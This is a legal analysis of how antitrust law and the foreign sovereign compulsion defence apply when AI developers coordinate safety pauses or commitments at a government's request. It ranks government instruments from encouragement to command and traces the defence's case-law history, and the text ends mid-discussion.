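# Foreign sovereign compulsion as an antitrust defence for AI firms that coordinate on safety at a government's request

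## Antitrust exposure when a government asks rival AI firms to coordinate

Under the foreign sovereign compulsion defence in United States antitrust law, a firm that took part in a forbidden agreement may escape liability if a foreign government ordered the conduct and threatened serious punishment for refusal. American courts developed the defence in disputes over goods such as Venezuelan crude oil and New Zealand dairy exports. European Union law has a similar defence, called state compulsion, for cases where the law required the conduct and left firms no room to compete.

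The subject now matters to the companies that build the most capable AI systems because governments have begun to bring these rivals together on safety. Their cooperation may be limited to sharing warnings about cyberattacks, or it may include a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow or limit the development or release of more capable models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the White House Accord of September 2026 as a voluntary pact with no formal enforcement mechanism. Paying subscribers have already sued four developers over an alleged deal to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

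Two governments can matter in any such case. The convening government brings the firms together or asks them to coordinate, and the forum is the country whose court or competition authority judges what they agreed. Much also depends on whether the convening government encouraged the firms or commanded them. It encourages them when it makes a request or gives approval or praise but a firm may lawfully refuse to coordinate, and it commands them when it issues a binding instruction backed by a sanction.

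### What competition law forbids between rivals

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) points out that a developer that stops work on its own initiative, even under public pressure, runs little risk because it has made no agreement. Two developers that agree with each other to stop run a greater risk, even without a signed document.

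The Department of Justice can prosecute cartels as crimes. The maximum fine for a company is $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017). Both agencies can also bring civil cases, as can state attorneys general and injured customers. Private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to act, and they collect three times their loss if they win.

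American courts judge most agreements between rivals by one of two standards. Under the per se rule, which covers price fixing, market division and agreements to restrict output, proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation, and the court does not consider justifications. Under the rule of reason, which governs most antitrust cases, the court examines how the agreement affected competition and weighs the harm against any competitive benefit. The standard a court applies to a safety agreement therefore determines whether the firms can try to justify it.

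The corresponding European Union rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between firms, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include arrangements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", wording that closely fits a pause in AI development. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the acting head of the European Commission's competition department, speaking of pricing algorithms, confirmed that enforcers do not need a formal agreement if they can show a concerted practice or an exchange of information.

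Where an arrangement restricts competition "by object", the Commission need not prove any actual effect on the market. This resembles the American per se rule, except that firms may still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). They must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that it leaves real competition in place. In 2008 the Court of Justice found a restriction by object in a plan by Irish beef processors to retire about a quarter of their industry's capacity. The processors defended the plan as the remedy for a crisis, but the Court held that the crisis could count only at the exemption stage. Developers who argued that a pause averts a catastrophe would probably also have to make that argument at the exemption stage, where they would have to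 prove all four conditions.

### Why a pause carries more risk than a shared warning

An agreement to stop training or releasing models is, in form, an agreement among competitors to produce less. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily condemn such agreements per se because the probability of harm is so high. The Court allowed for exceptions where judges have little experience with the type of arrangement, or where the product could not exist without some joint restraint, as a sports league cannot exist without common rules. Frontier AI might qualify for the first exception, but it is harder to argue that firms could not sell chatbots without agreeing on when to stop improving them.

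The antitrust risk of coordination depends heavily on its design. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting defined safety thresholds. Felstead analyses the scheme's four versions under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Purely voluntary pausing raises little concern. A contract in which the laboratories promise one another to pause runs a considerable risk of being held illegal per se. A middle version, in which each laboratory contracts separately with the same outside auditor, is easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output. If a law or regulation requires the pause, firms that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

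Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitment, mutual notice, verification and penalties for defection might make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

The firms might also lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act already reflects a judgment that competition serves the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more receptive to monitored pauses triggered by test results, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes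 that some professional codes have escaped per se treatment, and suggests that a professional body's rule against building unsafe AI might too, provided that it corrects a market failure and does not directly affect price or output. The paper presents this only as a colourable argument, and a pacing agreement would struggle to meet the condition on output.

Sharing technical information about threats carries much less antitrust risk, because each firm remains free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A 2014 policy statement from the two US antitrust agencies described properly designed sharing of threat signatures, indicators and defensive measures as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such exchanges from the antitrust laws when firms make them for cybersecurity purposes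 (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another statute guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to joint research ventures but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

Discussions between rival firms are no longer clearly safe under antitrust law once they turn to business plans. The 2014 statement does not necessarily resolve coordination on the pace of development, output, capabilities or release dates, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A meeting that a government convenes to discuss vulnerabilities could easily move on to those subjects. Whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection remains in dispute, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to a panel of contributors.

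The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission state that involvement or encouragement by US or foreign officials, without legal authority, does not immunise an arrangement that would otherwise break the law. They rely on *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), in which oil companies pointed to the government's knowledge of their gasoline-buying programmes. The Supreme Court held that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of the programmes and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had specified exactly how to obtain it.

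### How far national competition law reaches

Many countries apply their competition law to agreements made abroad that affect customers at home. More than 130 jurisdictions had competition laws by 2017. US law covers conduct involving imports into the United States, and other foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, even if the firms never mentioned the American market and it makes up a small part of their sales. The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result in *Wood Pulp* (1988), holding that Community competition law applied to producers outside the Community because they had carried out their price coordination inside it. Since the leading AI developers sell in dozens of countries, one agreement can expose them to several authorities at once, and an investigation in one country does not prevent another elsewhere.

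### Pleas that are easy to confuse

Firms that acted with a government's approval tend to invoke several doctrines together. When American buyers sued Chinese exporters of vitamin C for fixing prices, the exporters raised act of state, foreign sovereign compulsion and international comity in a single motion, according to Justia's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021). Each doctrine has its own test, and some protect only people or conduct that could never include a private AI developer or its actions.

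Foreign sovereign compulsion depends on what a foreign government ordered the defendant to do. The US agencies will decline to bring a case on this ground only if refusal would have brought penal or other severe sanctions, the firm could carry out the compelled conduct entirely within that government's territory, and the government was acting as a government and not as a trader. These criteria describe how the agencies use their discretion, so a private plaintiff may dispute them in court. The defence is justified by respect for equal sovereigns and by fairness to firms that are trying to obey every law that applies to them. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, state law determines whether the defence is available against a state antitrust claim.

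Under the **act of state doctrine**, American courts will not declare invalid an official act that a foreign state performed within its own territory. The doctrine would be at issue if, for example, China cancelled a developer's licence and a plaintiff could win only by having the court hold the cancellation void. It does not cover an agreement between private firms merely because a ministry approved or condoned it.

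**Foreign sovereign immunity** protects a foreign state from being sued. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends it to companies in which the state directly owns a majority of the shares, but makes an exception for commercial activity, which includes selling access to an AI model. The immunity would therefore do little for a state-owned developer, and a privately owned one cannot claim it.

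**International comity** gives courts and agencies more discretion. A court may decline a case, or an agency may choose not to bring one, out of respect for another state's laws and interests. The factors agencies consider include the effect on American commerce, the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy, and whether foreign enforcement would be adequate. An official policy that falls short of a command can lend some support to a comity claim, although it would not establish compulsion. Comity claims are strongest when there is a true conflict, meaning a firm cannot obey both countries' laws. In 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed the vitamin C claims on comity grounds, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* notes that the judges kept the true-conflict test separate from foreign sovereign compulsion.

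**Immunity under a country's own law** applies only within that country's legal system. Congress can exempt conduct from the Sherman Act, and a US state can shield private conduct if it clearly articulates a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the conduct. Neither kind of immunity binds foreign courts or regulators. In *Wood Pulp*, some of the American producers belonged to an export association that the Webb-Pomerene Act exempts from US antitrust law. The Court of Justice found no conflict with European law because the American statute permitted export cartels but did not require them.

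The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two US Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, protects petitioning, meaning genuine efforts to persuade a government to act. Rival developers may jointly ask Congress to order a pause, even if they hope to gain commercially from it, and the US agencies apply the same principle to lobbying of foreign governments. The doctrine does not protect an agreement among the firms themselves to pause, even if officials approve of it.

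### Which plea is available in which forum

The plea available to firms depends on whether the case is heard in the country whose government convened them. The table assumes that the competition law of the country hearing the case (the forum) applies to the agreement. Where an entry mentions compulsion, firms can attempt that plea, but it may well fail.

| Convening government | Forum: United States | Forum: European Union | Forum: another country |
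|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No foreign compulsion plea. Firms need an exemption or a binding requirement in US law. Petitioning protection covers their lobbying only. | State compulsion defence, if US law required the conduct. A US request or exemption does not suffice. | Whatever compulsion or comity rule local law contains. A US exemption has no force of its own. |
| China | Foreign sovereign compulsion, if China commanded conduct within China under severe sanction. Comity is a separate plea. | State compulsion defence, if Chinese law required the conduct. | In China, exemptions under Chinese law. Elsewhere, the local rule on foreign orders. |
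| Both | A Chinese command can support the plea. An American request or order cannot, though a binding US requirement is an answer under US law. | Each firm must point to a rule that bound it. A joint appeal by the two governments does not suffice. | In China, only the American order is foreign. Elsewhere, both are, and the local rule applies. |

A US developer that slows its work at the White House's request, and is then sued by its customers in a US court, cannot plead foreign compulsion because the US government is not foreign there. It needs protection under American law, and a government request does not provide it. Before the European Commission, the same developer can at least try to plead compulsion, because there the US is a foreign sovereign. It would have to point to a binding American rule and persuade the Commission that a rule from outside the EU counts. A Chinese developer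 that its government has ordered to slow down can likewise try the defence in a US court.

The American defence depends on who gave the command and where the firm carried it out, more than on the firm's nationality. A US company's research centre in China could invoke a Chinese order about work done there, but a Chinese company that joined a voluntary pact in Washington would have no foreign command to invoke in an American court. The US agencies would reject the defence if a foreign government ordered the American subsidiaries of several firms to fix prices in the United States. The defence would seem to fail for the same reason if Beijing ordered such subsidiaries to withhold a new model from American customers.

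When several governments jointly ask firms to coordinate, compulsion can be a defence for some of the firms and not others. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission give the example of three countries whose officials all urge their producers of a commodity to cut output together. One country then orders its firms to cut output, with substantial penalties for disobedience. Producers in the other two agree among themselves to match the cuts without being required to. The agencies would accept compulsion as a defence for the firms under orders and would consider themselves free to prosecute the rest, subject to comity. If Washington and Beijing jointly urged a slowdown in AI training and only Beijing made it compulsory, an American court applying the same reasoning could excuse the Chinese firms but not the American ones.

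## Telling a request from an order: what governments have asked of AI firms

Compulsion excuses only firms that were under orders, so a lawyer advising an AI developer has to classify the government's act before looking at the agreement. The act's name and press coverage are little help. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reported that the White House Accord "mandates" four layers of safeguards, although no company had to sign it.

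### Six questions to put to a government act

1. Who issued it, and under what legal power? A minister acting under a statute can usually bind a firm. A president speaking at a ceremony usually cannot, and nor can a trade association, even one with close ties to a ministry.
2. Is it in writing? A written instruction fixes the date and the terms. If officials gave the instruction by telephone, the firm has to reconstruct it from emails and witnesses, and the government may remember it differently.
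3. To whom is it addressed? An instruction to one developer does not bind its rivals, and a rule about services in one country does not usually govern sales elsewhere.
4. What happens to a firm that refuses? Prosecution, fines or the loss of a licence point to a command. Bad publicity or an official's displeasure usually points to encouragement.
5. Does it require rivals to coordinate, or only to reach a result? If a ministry orders every developer to test its models before release, each can comply alone, and an agreement between them on release dates would go beyond the order.
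6. How much choice does it leave? A firm may be under a real duty and still decide for itself how to meet it. It remains answerable for whatever it decided itself.

The American test for foreign compulsion depends mainly on the penalty for refusal, and the European test on how much room the law leaves for competition, so a firm needs good answers to several of these questions. The easiest to overlook is whether the order required the firms to coordinate. Even a fully binding order does not help firms accused of a cartel if they could have obeyed it without talking to each other.

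### Voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and sharing information about dangerous capabilities. The companies described the commitments as voluntary and intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No statute required the commitments, and the administration set no penalty for refusing them.

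In the 2023 text, however, signatories did undertake to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards and best practices. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for that purpose. If a customer challenged something the members agreed there, they could show that the White House wanted rivals to meet, but not that it required what they agreed.

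A US company that signs and then publicly breaks a promise of this kind might face a claim from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving the public. A company could avoid that risk by never signing, so the risk does little to turn the commitments into a command.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were again expressly voluntary. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, accepted them at the outset. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

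The Seoul wording comes closer to a commitment to pause than anything in the 2023 text, but each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from outsiders and, where appropriate, from its home government. A developer that halts a model under its own framework has therefore acted alone. A plaintiff might argue that the sixteen firms formed an agreement by making the same promise on the same day, but without a common threshold it would be hard to say what output they had agreed to withhold. The position would change if several of them privately aligned their thresholds, which no government asked them to do at Seoul.

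In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up under China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their own models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments closely resemble the Seoul text in subject matter.

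The source of the commitments is less clear here. The Alliance is an industry body, but a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plays a leading part in running it. Similar ties between a ministry and a trade body were central to the vitamin C case. But the commitments state no penalty for firms that stay out, and they let each signatory do its own testing. As written, they are encouragement, so a signatory that claimed it was ordered to take part would need evidence of what officials told it in private.

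### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026 together with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The signatories accepted four layers of controls. They are to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work. They are also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this. A company does all four internally or with its own contractor. The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible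 for developing its own technology safely", which suggests separate rather than joint duties.

The signatories also promised to coordinate by meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. The government did not supply the content of those standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies will have to settle such details among themselves, and a competition authority would treat the result as their own work. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may train or release a model. If the signatories agreed a slower schedule at one of their regular meetings, they could cite the Accord as the reason they met, but not as the reason for the schedule.

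Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which underlines that it is not legally binding. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su all attended the White House meeting but did not sign, which is better evidence that a firm could decline.

A lawyer looking for pressure in the document would point to its last lines, where the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Governments often obtain voluntary promises by mentioning the legislation that might otherwise follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the document's reference to legislation as vague, though it does keep a tougher federal regime possible. A law that Congress might pass puts less pressure on a firm than a penalty that an official can apply now. The companies also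 weakened the argument by stating that they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", so they will struggle to show that a government compelled them.

### Anthropic's export licence requirement

The clearest American order to an AI developer came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber defence. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive at 5:21pm that day to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for all customers.

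The instrument was an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control arm, can use such a letter to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Formally, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic did not have the licence.

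Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds that Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for refusal, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

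The order's issuer, written form, addressee and sanction all indicate a command. Whether Anthropic had a choice is harder to judge, because Lutnick ordered it to exclude foreign nationals and it excluded Americans as well. The company explained that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This plausibly explains why the wider shutdown was unavoidable on the first evening, but the explanation would become weaker with each week in which the company might have built a way to verify American customers. A firm that does more than an order requires has to show that it had no narrower way to comply for the whole period.

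The letter's legal basis is also open to doubt. Mayer Brown considers it novel for Commerce to treat a model itself as controlled technology and giving someone access to it as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau took the view that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau may not already have it. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreign nationals of every country.

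Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on huge numbers of another model's answers. If outsiders can extract a model's abilities that way, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay disputes this because, under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives had already asked Lutnick to identify his legal authority and explain whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. S&P Global (2026)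 later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

Despite these doubts, the letter was an order. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision but obeyed it the same day, as firms do when they face an order. The doubts could still matter in a foreign forum where the test is whether the law required the conduct, because a rival or regulator there could argue that it did not.

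The more serious limit is that the letter bound only one company. Anthropic could comply without speaking to OpenAI or Google, so there was no agreement to challenge and no need for a compulsion defence. If Commerce had sent identical letters to every leading developer, each would have stopped under its own duty, and there would still have been no agreement. Such an order would help firms accused of coordinating only if it required joint action or if no firm could obey it alone.

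### From order to commitments

Commerce partly lifted the controls on 26 June, when it allowed Mythos 5 to go to certain trusted partners, and withdrew them entirely on 30 June. Between those dates, the government moved from ordering Anthropic to bargaining with it. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes without further detail. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

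These promises fall between encouragement and command. Anthropic chose to make them, but two of its products were under a licence requirement at the time, and breaking the promises could bring that requirement back. It could argue that it had little choice about reporting malicious activity to Washington. It had less reason to feel compelled to coordinate with its competitors, because none of the three listed conditions required a deal with another developer.

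Anthropic nevertheless announced that it was cooperating with rivals on the day the controls ended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the company was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak would score higher the more it adds to existing tools, the more kinds of attack it enables, the less effort an attacker needs and the easier it is to find. Anthropic also promised to work with government and industry towards a "shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard".

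A shared scale for describing a weakness resembles the threat sharing that US agencies have long tolerated. The framework will also cover how developers should respond to jailbreaks, which could raise antitrust concerns if it led rivals to withdraw models together. Anthropic says it entered this work voluntarily, in response to events that an order had set off. The order led the companies to see a need for the framework but did not require them to create it.

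### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a softer intervention in the same month. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a "voluntary framework with AI developers" (White House, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, the relevant section cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

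The framework did not yet exist when GPT-5.6 was ready. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. The US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI broadly confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

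Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that customers needed clearance, but also that OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. OpenAI could still have made the final decision if it only received feedback, but not if customers needed clearance.

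Judged by the six questions, the episode looks like a request. Neither White House office cited a power to block the release, no one announced a penalty, and the executive order disclaimed a licensing regime. OpenAI called its own position voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. It also gave a business reason for agreeing, calling a short preview "the strongest path to broader availability".

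There is a respectable argument that the government's request to OpenAI amounted to an order. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's two best models off the market. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees the government turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who calls the regime "informal". The terms of the government's review were still hard to establish three months later, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to give policymakers full access to its framework for reviewing frontier models.

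In their letter, the House members also asked Lutnick whether officials had invited Anthropic to pause voluntarily before he issued the directive. If they had, and the company had refused, every later request would carry a visible threat, and a developer could argue that it agreed only to avoid a similar directive. Without such evidence, the threat remains an inference, and OpenAI's public statements would weigh heavily against it. In any case, the request, like the directive, concerned one company's release, so it would not have covered an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to stagger their launches.

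### Binding rules in China

Chinese regulators have imposed general legal duties on AI services, which no American official had attempted with the instruments described above. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulators. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Article 21 allows authorities to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Other Chinese laws add penalties up to criminal prosecution.

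A regulator can in practice keep a chatbot from the Chinese public by withholding acceptance of a filing, so the Measures can produce something like a delay in release. But they apply to each provider separately. No article requires Alibaba to consult Baidu about when to launch, and two developers that agreed to a common delay could not rely on the Measures as the source of their duty. The Measures also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes research and development that does not serve that public, and this exclusion would cover much of the training work that a pacing agreement would restrict.

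Later rules show how a government can obtain uniform conduct without an agreement among firms. Since 1 September 2025, a mandatory national standard has required Chinese providers to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and data embedded in the file. Rival services now label their output in similar ways because each must follow the same standard. If a foreign customer complained about the similarity, the rule would explain it without any agreement between the providers.

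### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

A joint request from the US and Chinese governments would be the most natural origin for a pacing agreement with worldwide effect, but they have not made one. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

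Both arrangements are between states and place no duty on any company. A developer would have a duty only if one of the governments turned a shared conclusion into a domestic law, licence condition or order. Beijing has reportedly rejected a slowdown as well, so a Chinese developer that joined a pacing agreement could not currently claim that its own government had even encouraged it.

### The instruments from encouragement to command

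Most of the rows below describe encouragement, and only the last two describe commands in the full sense. The rows are ordered by how much a reluctant firm had to fear from refusing.

| Instrument | Issuer and legal power | Consequence of refusal | What it asks about coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Two governments, acting towards each other | None, since it asks nothing of firms | Nothing |
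| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korea, no legal power over signatories | None stated | Each firm sets its own thresholds |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Industry alliance with ministry ties | None stated | Each firm does its own testing |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US administration, no statute | None stated | Firms join a forum on shared standards |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | US president and six companies, no legal force | None; several firms attended without signing | Firms meet regularly on standards |
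| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices, no stated power | None stated; a rival had just received an order | Nothing; it concerned one firm |
| Anthropic's commitments to Commerce, June 2026 | Commerce Department, with export controls in reserve | Possible return of the licence requirement | Work with government on protocols, with no duty to deal with rivals |
| Chinese generative AI measures, in force since August 2023 | Seven agencies, binding regulation | Suspension of service and other legal penalties | Nothing; each provider complies alone |
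| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary, under export control law that critics say he exceeded | Criminal and civil penalties | Nothing; it bound one firm |

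## Proving foreign compulsion in a United States court

No government is known to have ordered rival AI developers to slow down together, so American courts have never considered compulsion in an AI case. A Chinese developer that obeyed such an order and was then sued in New York would have to rely on decisions from other industries, namely bananas, vanadium, watches and oil. Few defendants have won on this ground, and the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the defence exists.

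A defendant has to establish five things:

1. The foreign government commanded the conduct and did more than permit or approve it.
2. Refusal would have brought a severe sanction.
3. The government was acting as a government and not as a trader.
4. The firm could carry out the conduct inside that government's territory.
5. The order covered the very restraint that the plaintiff attacks.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission apply all five in their 2017 guidelines on international enforcement. The guidelines were still on the Justice Department's website in August 2025, and *Antitrust and International Commerce*, a chapter in the ninth edition of the treatise *Antitrust Law Developments*, cites them as the agencies' international policy. But the agencies can withdraw guidelines at any time, as they did in December 2024 with those on collaboration among competitors, so a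 lawyer should confirm that the 2017 text still stands before relying on it. Because the guidelines govern only the agencies' own enforcement choices, a defendant in a customer's lawsuit has to base its defence on court decisions.

### How the defence arose

In *American Banana v. United Fruit* (1909), an American company accused United Fruit of getting Costa Rican soldiers to seize its plantation and halt work on its railway. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held for the Supreme Court that the Sherman Act did not extend to acts done in foreign countries, so a firm acting abroad hardly needed a compulsion defence. He added that even if United Fruit had induced the seizure, an American court could not inquire into the motives of a sovereign state.

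The Court soon narrowed the rule. *United States v. Sisal Sales Corp.* (1927) concerned American banks and companies that had obtained laws in Mexico and Yucatán giving them a monopoly on sisal, a fibre used for rope and twine. The Court let the government's case go ahead because the defendants had conspired in the United States and brought about forbidden results there. By 1962 it accepted that the Act reached foreign agreements that were meant to affect American trade and did, so a firm could now break American law by doing what another country's law demanded.

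The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware was the first court to rule on foreign compulsion as an antitrust defence, in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970). Interamerican planned to refine cheap Venezuelan crude in Bayonne, New Jersey. Its customs licence exempted it from import quotas and tariffs as long as it sold abroad or to ships in New York harbour. It received three cargoes in early 1960. On 2 and 4 March, a commission under Venezuela's Ministry of Mines and Hydrocarbons summoned the two companies that had produced the oil and told them that no more of it could go to Interamerican.

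The ministry objected to Interamerican's low prices and to its plan to sell in Canada and Europe, which Venezuela did not regard as natural markets for its oil. Officials also disliked one of the company's principal shareholders, Miguel Moreno, who had served the junta that took power in a 1948 coup. The producers stopped selling, the trading company Amoco could find no other suitable oil, and Interamerican closed in August 1960. It then sued Amoco and the producers for organising a boycott.

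Chief Judge Caleb Wright ruled for the defendants without a trial. He reasoned that when a nation compels a trade practice, firms' acts there become in effect acts of the sovereign, and the Sherman Act forbids only the anticompetitive practices of persons and corporations. He called genuine compulsion a complete defence, although the boycott had harmed a business in New Jersey.

### A command and not approval

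In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court refused to treat a government's grant of market power to a private firm as an order to exclude a supplier. During the Second World War, Canada appointed a Union Carbide subsidiary as its exclusive purchasing agent for vanadium, a metal used to strengthen steel. Continental Ore, an American supplier, lost its Canadian business and alleged that Union Carbide had used the subsidiary to shut it out. The Court did not excuse the companies, because no Canadian official had told the subsidiary to stop buying from Continental. Canadian law let the subsidiary choose its suppliers, and it had made that choice itself.

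The same problem could arise if a Chinese ministry appointed one developer to draw up a safety timetable for the industry. The appointment would be official and the ministry might welcome the result, but the developer and the rivals that agreed to its timetable would have chosen the terms themselves. They would need evidence that the ministry had imposed the timetable.

The Swiss watch industry had far more state support but still lost. Its main trade organisations had bound their members to a Collective Convention that regulated production, prices and exports. The U.S. Tariff Commission, now the International Trade Commission, described the Swiss government's close support for this system. From 1931 the state held six of the sixteen votes for directors of a holding company that controlled key parts makers. From 1934 it generally granted export permits for unassembled movements and separate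 parts only if the sale conformed to the industry's own agreements. In 1936 it authorised a government department to make the industry's minimum prices binding on every watchmaker, including firms that had not signed.

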